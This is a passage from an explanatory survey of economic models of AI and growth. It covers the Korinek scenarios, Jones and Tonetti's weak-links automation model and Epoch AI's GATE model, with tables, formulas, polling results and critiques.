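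The elasticity of substitution makes little difference to output by 2030. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 would increase the approximate output gain in the substantial scenario from 9.0 to 9.4 percent. The effect is small because machine work becomes only 57 percent more productive in that scenario, and essential human tasks limit output much more when machine work becomes many times more abundant.

Because the amount of work AI does matters so much, it is the best early sign of which path the economy is on. In the three scenarios, AI does about 2, 3 and 4.5 percent of all work by mid-2027. Almost all of the difference in GDP between the scenarios comes after 2027. Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI is improving and spreading. National GDP figures will be a poor guide over that period, since an ordinary recession or boom could easily hide the small differences between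 scenarios.

### When capital is slow to arrive

Economists have not directly measured how quickly capital would respond to AI. Korinek and colleagues used a value of 3, half an earlier long-run estimate. They acknowledge that this allows more new capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They chose a fairly high value because computers do much of the automated work, investors around the world finance them, and builders can put up new capacity in a year or two.

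| Elasticity of capital supply | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited supply at the old price | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

Without extra capital, the approximate formula would give an output gain of 3.2 percent in the substantial scenario, the same as the TFP gain. When capital is scarce, firms that want to automate bid up its price, and the owners of existing capital benefit. With an elasticity of 1, average wages end up lower in both scenarios than they would be without AI.

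The worst combination for workers is AI that replaces many people but saves little on each task. Korinek and colleagues test a case that takes AI's reach, use and gain per task from the substantial scenario and the obstacles for workers from the extreme scenario, with a capital elasticity of 1. GDP is 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, but labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84 percent of the economy's gain. In the standard extreme scenario it would take a little more than a third, because the gain is much larger.

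The assumption is demanding when the capital stock is converted to dollars. In the model, capital is worth about 3.5 times yearly GDP. Anthropic's figures imply a 2030 GDP of about $33.5 trillion without AI, so the capital stock would be about $117 trillion. The substantial scenario needs about $16 trillion more than that, or $4.6 trillion a year for three and a half years from mid-2026. That yearly amount is six times what the five large technology companies were forecast to spend in 2026. The extreme scenario needs about $66 trillion more, roughly half of everything the country would produce over the same period.

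These sums are large partly because the model treats all capital as the same. In the substantial scenario, replacing $100,000 of a worker's time takes $64,000 a year of capital services. At a rental price of 11.5 percent, that requires about $560,000 of capital. But AI chips lose value much faster than buildings. If a chip lost a quarter of its value each year and its owner still earned 6.5 percent, the rental price would be 31.5 percent, and $64,000 a year would require only about $200,000 of chips. But firms would have to replace those chips often, so the continuing cost would be higher. A model with separate kinds of capital would imply less investment at first, but even a third of $66 trillion would be far beyond current spending. The extreme scenario's GDP figure therefore looks too high for 2030, even if its assumptions about AI are right.

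### Why faster research adds so little

AI also speeds up research in the model, but only slightly. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than without AI. The growth rate of ideas in the final year rises from 1.67 to 2.02 percent.

Part of the reason is that, in the model, AI does not change the share of GDP spent on research, so it can make research much faster only by making the whole economy much larger. If GDP is 5 percent higher, research spending is also 5 percent higher, which raises a TFP growth rate of 1.00 percent to at most 1.05 percent.

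Diminishing returns then reduce the effect. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that a lasting 1 percent rise in research spending eventually raises the stock of ideas by 0.35 percent. The extreme scenario's increase in research, 0.28 in logarithms, would eventually produce about 10 percent more ideas (0.28 × 0.35). Most of that gain would take decades, but the model stops in 2030.

A further reason is that new ideas in the model only make human labour more productive, and never improve AI or help it take over more tasks. Korinek and colleagues explain that any gains from AI improving itself are already included in the assumed gain per task. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require such self-improvement. AI research done by AI could therefore be the main cause of the extreme scenario while barely appearing in its research figures.

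The 0.6 percent is therefore weak evidence about how much automated research could matter. Korinek and colleagues call it a likely lower bound, and some of the outside economists also thought the model might underestimate the effect of automated research. The model has no link from research back to automation, so it cannot produce hyperbolic growth.

### What Americans expect

In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults about AI for the study. One question listed eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would do each as well as a skilled professional. Twenty-four percent thought AI could already build and maintain a software product. Fifty-two percent expected it to run a small online business profitably without employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level discovery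 by then. Another 40 percent said AI would never make one.

The other questions covered how widely people would use AI at work, whether it would replace or assist them, how much time it would save, and how long displaced workers would take to find a new occupation. Korinek and colleagues turned each person's answers into inputs for the model. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path, with growth of 5.3 percent a year. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3 to 19 percent and annual growth from 3 to 10 percent.

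The median is close to the substantial scenario, but respondents never forecast GDP itself. When Karger and colleagues asked for a GDP forecast directly, the median answer from the public was 2.5 percent growth. People may expect capable AI without expecting it to double the growth rate, or they may not have worked out what their other answers imply.

The results also depend heavily on how survey answers are converted into model inputs. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks, which Korinek and colleagues converted to 71 percent of cognitive work. But when workers in cognitive jobs were asked about their own hours, their median answer was that AI would be able to do 27 percent of their work by 2030. Using that figure would lower the share of tasks affected to 0.17 (0.27 × 0.62), below the modest scenario's 0.20. If the other median answers stayed the same, the GDP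 gain would fall to about 4 percent.

The question about time savings could bias the result the other way, because it covered tasks that suit today's AI, so the 2030 figure includes no improvement in time savings. About 30 percent of respondents said AI saves no time even on those tasks, while 49 percent said it cuts the time by at least half.

*The AI expectations gap*, a follow-up by Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), compared answers from the public and Anthropic's staff. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of staff and 26 percent of the public said it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less. Ninety-one percent of staff expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), reports that staff answers gave a median growth rate of 17.1 percent in 2030, while the public's gave 5.4 percent. Different beliefs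 about time savings contributed most to that gap.

Staff know more about what AI can do, but they also do work that suits it unusually well, especially programming. Their time savings are a poor guide to the savings in an average office, so a growth forecast that applies them to the whole economy is likely to be too high.

### Limits

The model has no robotics, so AI never does the physical work that makes up much of the other 38 percent of employment. Korinek and colleagues therefore do not extend the scenarios beyond 2030. Capable robots would raise output further and could remove the shortage of manual workers that raises their wages by a third in the extreme scenario. The model also leaves out gains from better versions of existing machines, because it holds fixed the productivity of tasks that machines already did before 2024.

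The model also leaves out demand. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the model calculates GDP from what the economy can produce, regardless of whether anyone can buy it. Unemployment of 12 percent would normally reduce spending and cause more layoffs. Building data centres has the opposite effect, adding to demand in the years before AI raises output. The model includes neither effect, and it also omits financial crises, new laws and catastrophic accidents.

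Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the substantial one is not a central forecast. Some of the outside economists considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some also doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink. For example, if cheaper software led customers to buy much more of it, companies might need more programmers, but the model's low elasticity rules this out.

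## Weak links: the Jones and Tonetti model

In the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, the difficulty of substituting between tasks barely affects output by 2030, because AI makes the work it does at most 2.2 times as productive. Over several decades, machines could become hundreds of times more productive, and growth might then depend on the tasks that only people can do. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, model this possibility in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). They first estimate how much American growth since 1950 came from automation, then simulate how further automation, including by AI, might change growth over the next two centuries.

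Jones and Tonetti call the slow-improving tasks weak links. The idea goes back to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory. Conversable Economist explains that the name comes from the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and that better engines or computers would not have saved the shuttle.

### Why unlimited output of some tasks is not enough

Suppose a traveller covers half of a route by train and half on foot, both at 5 kilometres an hour. If the train becomes infinitely fast, the average speed rises only to 10 kilometres an hour, because the walk takes as long as before.

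An economy in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5 follows the same arithmetic. Let *Y* be total output, *Y*₁ the amount of the first task, and α₁ a weight for its importance. Then:

1/*Y* = α₁/*Y*₁ + α₂/*Y*₂ + α₃/*Y*₃ + …

For other values of σ, let *p* = (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive whenever σ is between 0 and 1. The general formula is:

*Y*^(−*p*) = α₁*Y*₁^(−*p*) + α₂*Y*₂^(−*p*) + α₃*Y*₃^(−*p*) + …

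If the first task becomes unlimited, its term shrinks to zero because its exponent is negative. The other terms are positive and don't change, so *Y*^(−*p*) cannot fall below their sum, and *Y* therefore cannot rise above a finite ceiling. The proof works however many tasks become unlimited, as long as at least one does not. In the earlier builder example, the ceiling is 200.

The result fails when the elasticity σ is 1 or more. When σ is 2, for example, the exponents are positive, so one infinite term makes total output infinite.

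Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, including a review of many estimates that puts the average at 0.3 and two recent papers that find values between 0.4 and 0.7. Those estimates should be higher than σ, because firms can replace labour with capital partly by automating more tasks, while σ measures only substitution between tasks. The choice of 0.3 is uncertain, since Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 and cite some estimates above 1.

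### What free software would be worth

The same formula shows how much richer an economy would become if one kind of work became free and unlimited. Let *s* be the share of total income that goes to that work. In a competitive market, each task's share equals its term in the formula divided by *Y*^(−*p*), so the shares add up to 1. Making a task free removes its term and leaves 1 − *s*:

(*Y*_new/*Y*_old)^(−*p*) = 1 − *s*

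Raising both sides to the power −1/*p*, which is −σ/(1 − σ), gives the gain:

*Y*_new/*Y*_old = (1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and output is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). Jones and Tonetti put software at about 2 percent of American GDP. An infinite supply of free software would therefore multiply output by 1/0.98, an increase of about 2 percent.

| Share of income that becomes free | Output multiplied by, if σ is 0.3 | If σ is 0.5 | If σ is 0.9 |
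|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 25 |
| 60% (all labour) | 1.48 | 2.5 | 3,815 |

The gain depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.9, free software alone would make the country 20 percent richer, because people could more easily use software in place of other things. For large shares of income, a σ of 0.5 would give a gain comparable to a good decade of growth, while a σ of 0.9 would transform the economy.

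Each figure in the table is a one-time rise in the level of output. If 30 percent of the economy became free over 20 years and σ were 0.5, growth would be about 1.8 percentage points a year higher during those years and would then return to its old rate.

Most of the gain also arrives long before the price of software reaches zero. With σ at 0.5, ten times as much software raises output by 1.8 percent, and another tenfold increase adds less than 0.2 percent. A company that can serve its next million customers at almost no cost may become very profitable, but once its service is cheap, making it even cheaper adds little to GDP.

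The 2 percent figure is a limited guide to AI for two reasons. It is based on the publishing industry, which includes software publishers, so it leaves out the programmers whom banks and other companies employ. More importantly, it covers only the work that software does now. If AI takes over tasks that people do, the relevant share is much larger. Jones and Tonetti consider what would happen if AI made half of all labour free. That half represents cognitive work and is worth a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by 19 percent (they give 18 percent because of rounding).

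That calculation holds the amount of all other work fixed, as if the displaced workers stayed at home. If the displaced half of the workforce moved into the remaining jobs and did them equally well, labour there would double and, with the same amount of capital, output would rise by 48 percent instead of 19. For software, moving the industry's people and machines to other work would raise the gain from 2 percent to 4 percent when σ is 0.5. The formula without reallocation is closer to the truth in the first few years, before people have retrained, but neither version produces lasting fast growth.

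### Spending moves to what stays scarce

The second tenfold increase in software adds so little because the first one cuts software's share of income from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Spending has moved elsewhere, so there is little left to save on software. This shift is an example of Baumol's cost disease. In slides from 2025, Jones describes growth as limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

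Computers offer a test of whether the elasticity is above 1. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, and firms use computers almost everywhere. If the elasticity were above 1, computers' share of national income should be growing. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent because computer prices fell faster than use grew.

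This is good evidence that computing has been a poor substitute for other inputs, even over 25 years, which gave firms time to reorganise. It is weaker evidence about AI, because earlier computers could do only a narrow range of tasks. The figures also come from a 2024 data release that predates most of the recent surge in spending on AI data centres.

The same effect can raise the pay of people whose work remains essential. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than people. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and they earn more. They do many things besides reading scans, so automating part of the job made the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a driverless car does the whole job.

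### How much past growth came from automation

In Jones and Tonetti's model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm chooses whichever is cheaper. A firm automates a task when machines improve enough to match the cost of labour. The two cost the same at that point, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because the machines now doing the task keep improving quickly.

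TFP growth is therefore the sum of two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × (machines' improvement − workers' improvement)

The baseline includes workers' improvement at their own tasks and any productivity growth that affects all tasks equally. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the formula gives −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, and at least 3 points faster in every industry Jones and Tonetti examined.

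Official statistics do not record how fast people or machines improve at individual tasks, so Jones and Tonetti work these rates out in steps:

1. They estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67 to 19 percent, which means that firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.
2. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks. With σ at 0.3, this raises the productivity of labour by 1.43 points for every 1 percent of human tasks automated, or about 2.4 points a year.
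3. The productivity of labour, measured from official data and adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year. Automation accounts for all of it, which leaves −0.1 percent for the baseline.
4. Since TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, the machines' lead must explain the rest.

The statistics already remove the effect of better education, so the idea that workers have hardly improved at their own tasks is less odd than it may sound. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better at writing an essay without a computer than a graduate in 1950.

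They then calculate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones. Spending would have shifted away from the automated tasks until capital's share of income fell from about a third to almost nothing. At least 87 percent of later TFP growth would not have happened. TFP would have risen by about 12 percent over 73 years instead of rising 2.4-fold.

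| Sector and starting year | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead over workers, at least | TFP growth lost without new automation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950 | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Farming, 1950 | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987 | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987 | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail, 1987 | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
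| Software and publishing, 1987 | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The losses are smaller in the individual industries partly because most of the industry calculations start in 1987, so the missing automation has less time to have an effect. The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast without new automation. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that researchers would probably have worked on different things in that case.

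### How reliable is the accounting?

The first step is the most doubtful, because no agency measures the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector, such as engine assembly in car making, and to estimate how far firms had automated each one at different dates. They then averaged the answers.

In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measure of automation the "weak link" in their results and warned that better data could change them. In the March draft, halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate cuts machines' measured lead in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the finding that automation drove growth no longer holds. It also lowers the share of tasks that machines did in 2023 from 81 percent to about 64 percent. An error of that size seems hard to rule out, because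 the estimate depends on how one divides the economy into tasks.

The results are less sensitive to the elasticity, σ. With σ at 0.1, the lead is still 2.2 points and the lost growth is 57 percent. With σ at 0.5, the lead rises to 6.2 points.

To apply the method, Jones and Tonetti also assume that the tasks firms automate first use at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what is hard for people, such as long calculations, is easy for machines, while things people do without thinking, such as walking, are hard for machines. Work that takes people a long time uses a lot of labour, which makes it expensive and a good candidate for automation.

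The estimates have changed with each version of the paper. In January, the machines' lead was at least 5 points, and freezing automation removed essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of Jones and Tonetti's February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation. The 87 percent figure comes from the March draft. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November 2026, and its numbers may differ.

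### Simulating the next two centuries

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends a fixed share of output on research, research produces ideas, and ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Ideas also get harder to find. Each time the stock of ideas doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes eight times as much research.

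In the first set of simulations, machines throughout the economy keep improving at the rate of the past 70 years. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, according to the March draft's introduction, though the draft's graph seems to show growth reaching that rate around 2060. By 2060, people are only 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. That gain was 19 percent in the January draft and about 15 percent in Jones's May slides.

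In the second set, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. By May, Jones had raised the 2040 figure to 13 percent. Jones and Tonetti emphasise that even this explosion is slow, taking about 40 years.

In this second case, the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, and growth passes 5 percent by 2026. The American economy is still growing at about 2 percent, so a better reading of the dates is that income would become infinite about 40 years after the whole economy began to behave like the computer industry, whenever that happened.

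Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. An extra 1 percent of output pays for research that eventually adds a third of a percent to the stock of ideas. In the first set of simulations, each 1 percent increase in that stock eventually raises output per person by 2.86 percent, through better machines and more automation. The product of the two effects is a Φ of 0.95, so each extra 1 percent of output leads to another 0.95 percent.

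Because Φ is below 1, each round of the loop is slightly smaller than the last, and growth settles at a constant rate. That rate is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth, which gives 19 percent a year when population grows by 1 percent. The economy would take centuries to approach that rate. In the computer-industry case Φ is 2.06, so each round is larger than the last and growth is hyperbolic.

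The slow start is a much more robust result than the long-run rate of 19 percent, which should not be read as a forecast. The long-run rate would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 instead of 0.95, and zero without population growth.

The long-run outcome also depends on the last few tasks. Jones and Tonetti compare three cases:

- If machines can eventually do everything, capital receives all income and growth explodes.
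- If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. Workers then receive all income, because their labour is the only scarce input.
- If the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, capital's share stays near 36 percent and the outcome depends on Φ.

When machines improve at their historical rate, the three paths look almost the same for 75 years, so no one could tell from growth statistics during that time which path the economy was on.

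### Jones's own reading

Jones (2026) presents the argument for a wider audience in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay published that summer. Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects weak links to delay the large gains. For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting.

The essay describes one future in which AI sharply accelerates growth and another in which it is the latest in a line of inventions that have kept growth at 2 percent. Jones thinks reality will probably fall in between. According to Huxiu's Chinese translation of the essay, growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. The translation also discloses that Anthropic approached Jones about a job after the essay had reached the proof stage, and that he has been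 on leave from Stanford to work there since 30 June 2026.

Jones points out that weak links might bring the dangers of AI sooner even as they delay the benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link, while a company needs every link to work before it can sell a product. AI that is superhuman at programming could therefore help someone hack the financial system long before it transforms the economy.

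### Could automation come much faster?

The investor Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects a growth rate of at least 30 percent by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation. McCluskey largely accepts the model but rejects its reliance on the historical rate of automation. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI systems that can learn many kinds of work. McCluskey thinks robots will match a typical human worker by about 2030, after which the elasticity between human and machine tasks will hardly matter.

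Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023. For that share to fall to 1 percent by 2030, firms would have to automate about 34 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. That is about eight times their estimate of the rate in the computer industry and 20 times their estimate for private business since 1950.

AI's progress in mathematics and programming makes a sharp break with history plausible for cognitive work. But by the earlier calculation, making all cognitive work free would give a one-time increase in output of 19 percent, or 48 percent if the displaced workers took other jobs. McCluskey's forecast therefore depends on robots. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that they expect people to keep for decades, including rewiring an old building and calming a patient with dementia at night. McCluskey expects machines to be more productive than people by about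 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires, and argues that robot hardware now needs only ordinary engineering.

Jones's main counterexample is the self-driving car. Driverless cars completed a desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in 2005, but more than 20 years later they are still spreading slowly. According to the blog Future Economist, Jones acknowledged at a talk in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's recent progress, but thought they might be overlooking obstacles to using it widely. Moll and Imas similarly accept that AI's abilities are growing extremely fast, but expect long delays before economic growth speeds up.

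Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task by the same percentage. In reality, Coey argues, whoever removes a weak link can make a fortune, so innovators will concentrate on those tasks. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia find a related effect in a model where machines learn from data. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, capital flows toward the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading.

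The best reply to Coey's objection is that inventors have always profited from replacing expensive labour, so the historical rate of automation already includes the effect of this incentive. The objection is strongest if AI makes inventors better at solving whichever problem pays most, because they could then remove a weak link faster than they have in the past.

Coey also doubts that ideas will remain as hard to find once AI helps scientists search and combine earlier work. Suppose AI made ideas easier to find, so that after the stock of ideas doubled, sustaining growth took four times as much research instead of eight times. If machines otherwise improved as in the past, Φ in the model would rise from 0.95 to 1.43, and growth would eventually explode. A rough formula for the time this takes, 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth), gives 116 years when growth starts at 2 percent, so easier research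 changes the long-run outcome far more than the next few decades. But the model does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot show what would happen if AI rapidly improved itself.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an AI system that does a task already counts as capital, and firms can build more of it. Digital workers would change the results only if they could do the tasks that are now weak links, so the main question is again how fast automation happens. Weak links matter less in Epoch AI's GATE model, which includes such workers.

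### Could firms work around the weak links?

Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks, all of which existed in 1950 and are still necessary today. Firms can adopt new ways of doing a task, as farmers did when they replaced the ox and plough with the tractor, but they cannot drop a task or merge it with another.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives firms more freedom to decide how to group the steps of production into tasks and jobs. AI can complete several consecutive steps without a person in between. Suppose AI gathers the data for a report and drafts the text, but a person reformats the data before the drafting. The person needs 5 minutes for the reformatting and 10 minutes to take over the work and hand it back. If AI's reformatting needs only 8 minutes of correction at the end, the firm saves 7 minutes by giving AI all three steps, even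 though the person is better at reformatting.

As AI improves, separate chains of automated steps can join up, so a small gain in quality can produce a large gain in productivity. A weak link in the middle of a process may therefore disappear before machines can do that step as well as people. Someone may still have to check the finished work, and that checking can itself be a weak link.

In the growth model, this kind of reorganisation would mean a higher σ or faster automation. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5, with the other inputs unchanged, would lift Φ from about 1 to 1.3 by Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, enough for growth to explode eventually even at the historical rate of automation. The falling income share of computers suggests that past reorganisation was not enough to make computing a good substitute for everything else.

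AI might also make people better at the work they keep. In the model, computers never make workers better at the tasks people still do, but a nurse with a good AI assistant might look after more patients. Coey suggests that people and machines may do many of the hardest tasks together. Jones and Tonetti's accounting shows little sign that better tools have raised productivity in this way, since the baseline is close to zero. But if ChatGPT overestimated automation by a factor of two, the baseline could be as high as 1.1 percent a year, which is nearly all of TFP growth.

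Some weak links have nothing to do with labour. Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create more land or natural resources, and that political and organisational change can hold growth back. McCluskey also expects weak links to remain after robots can do most human work, but thinks they will be limits such as energy supply.

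## Workers that can be built like machines: Epoch AI's GATE model

Investment can produce more machines but not more human workers, so Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that people cannot readily scale up as the economy grows.

AI that could do every job would remove this limit. The workers would be chips running copies of a model, so investment could increase the supply of labour as it does the supply of machines. Most projections of explosive growth rely on this step, but how much growth it produces depends on what the chips cost.

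### Growth when machines do all the work

Suppose machines, including computers running AI, do all the work in an economy. Let *v* be the output that a dollar of capital produces in a year, *s* the share of output that people invest, and δ the fraction of capital that wears out each year. Then:

growth = *s* × *v* − δ

Investment now buys workers along with their equipment, so *v* stays constant as the economy expands. With a fixed human workforce, *v* falls as the number of machines grows. If people invest 25 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, growth stops when *v* reaches 0.20, because all investment then goes into replacing worn-out machines.

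Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put American output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at $70 trillion, so each dollar of capital produced about 29 cents a year. At that rate, a fully automated economy would grow by about 2 percent a year (0.25 × 0.29 − 0.05), about as fast as the economy grows now. To grow by 30 percent, it would need each dollar of capital to produce $1.40 a year (*v* = 1.4), which would cover the capital's cost in under nine months instead of almost three and a half years. Explosive growth therefore requires both automation and AI capital that repays its cost quickly.

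How quickly it does so depends on *c*, the capital needed for an AI system that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu use a standard production formula in which labour receives 70 percent of income, and assume that investors divide their money between AI workers and other capital in whatever proportion maximises growth. Their result implies *v* = 1,262/*c*^0.7. The table uses this formula with the same saving and depreciation as before.

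| Capital cost of one AI worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 0.30 | 2.5% |
| $50,000 | 0.65 | 11% |
| $15,000 | 1.5 | 33% |

The $15,000 is Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate. They start from a best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and price that much computing at 2023 rates. With a higher estimate of 10^16 operations a second, the cost would be $150,000 and growth would be ordinary. They expect computing to become 10 to 100 times cheaper over the 10 to 20 years that sufficiently capable AI might take to arrive, which would strengthen their case.

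The projection of 33 percent growth at $15,000 per AI worker leaves out the cost of robots and the short life of chips. An industrial robot for a job such as spot welding cost about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, the total of $115,000 would reduce growth to 4 percent. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production would make robots cheaper, but a figure based on computing alone is too low for physical work. Because chips have a short life, AI workers would also lose value over time. If they lost 30 percent of their value each year, growth at $15,000 per worker would fall to 15 percent.

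Slow construction reduces growth less than one might expect. When Erdil and Besiroglu assume that investment lags savings by about three years, growth before depreciation falls from 35 percent to 22 percent.

### Chips that build chips

The growth rate in this formula is constant, however high it is. Growth becomes hyperbolic only if *v* rises as the economy expands, which happens when there are increasing returns to scale.

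Research is one source of increasing returns, as it is in human economies. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1 percent more research eventually raises productivity by 0.32 percent. Given that estimate, growth would accelerate even if a scarce resource held back production, as long as doubling workers and machines raised output by more than about 60 percent.

Another source is that developers can use extra chips both to run more copies of a model and to train a better one. Epoch AI illustrates this with an economy whose only product is chips. Let *K* be the number of chips, *T* the total computing spent on training, and *q* the share of chips used for training. The remaining chips run AI workers that build more chips:

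- new chips per period = (1 − *q*) × *K* × *T*^*c*
- new training per period = *q* × *K*

As in the earlier discussion of increasing returns, *c* measures how much training improves the workers. The number of chips grows at the rate (1 − *q*) × *T*^*c*, so each doubling of *T* multiplies the growth rate by 2^*c*.

The next table shows the solutions to these equations for *c* = 1, with *K* and *T* both starting at 1. It compares an economy that uses half its chips for training with one that keeps its first model and uses all its chips to run it.

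| Periods | Chips with no further training | Chips with half used for training | Growth rate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 84% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 170% |
| 2.5 | 12 | 20 | 309% |
| 3 | 20 | 399 | 1,412% |
| 3.14 | 23 | infinite | infinite |

The economy that trains AI is behind for the first two periods because it uses half of its chips for training instead of production. Once its AI workers are capable enough, it pulls ahead very quickly.

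This example illustrates a tendency and is not a forecast. It assumes that chips never wear out, that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and that production needs no sand, electricity or factories. It also relies on a tradeoff between training a model and running it, which eventually stops holding.

### How GATE works

Epoch AI's full model, *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, 2025), replaces the chip economy with a simulated world economy that starts in 2025. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption and investment in chips, research and ordinary capital. The planner aims to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible, giving future consumption less weight than present consumption.

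**Investment in computing.** The simulation starts with about $200 billion a year of spending on AI chips. Buying chips faster raises their price, because chip factories take about two years to build. Under the model's default formula, buyers pay 1.3 times the normal price per chip to add 10 percent to the world's stock within a year, and ten times to add 100 percent. About 30 percent of the stock wears out each year. The model also caps total computing, based on how much heat the Earth can shed.

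In GATE, research gives chips more computing power per dollar and lets software do more with each operation. Software improvements apply to every chip already in use, while hardware improvements apply only to new ones. Both have diminishing returns and slow as they approach assumed physical limits. The model multiplies the number of operations by software efficiency to get "effective compute", its single measure of AI resources.

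In GATE, the share of tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute used to train the largest model. The share starts at 10 percent, begins to rise when effective compute reaches about 10^30.6 operations, and gains about 15 percentage points with each further tenfold increase. It reaches 100 percent at 10^36.5 operations, about 60 billion times the largest training run when the simulation begins. That figure for full automation comes from comparisons with the human brain and with evolution, and GATE allows values from 10^33 to 10^41. Letting a model reason for longer can substitute for up to about 300 times as much training compute.

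In GATE, "digital workers" run on the computing power left over after training. On any task AI can do, a digital worker is a perfect substitute for a person. The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so the tasks that still need people limit total output. Task output combines with ordinary capital to produce goods and services, part of which the planner invests in more AI.

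The assumed cost of digital workers explains much of what follows. GATE assumes that replacing one person takes 10^15 operations a year for the easiest task and 10^24 for the hardest. At the model's starting price for hardware, the chips needed would cost a tenth of a cent and $1 million respectively. For a task 30 percent of the way along the scale, they would cost about 50 cents, so AI labour for the easiest third of tasks is practically free in GATE as soon as an AI model can do the work. By comparison, at the earlier estimate of $1.50 an hour, even Kimi K2.6 would cost $3,000 for a working year, though it would write far more than a person.

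### How much growth comes from partial automation

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in simulations with default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. Growth passes 30 percent a year when AI can do about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They had expected weak links to hold growth back for longer.

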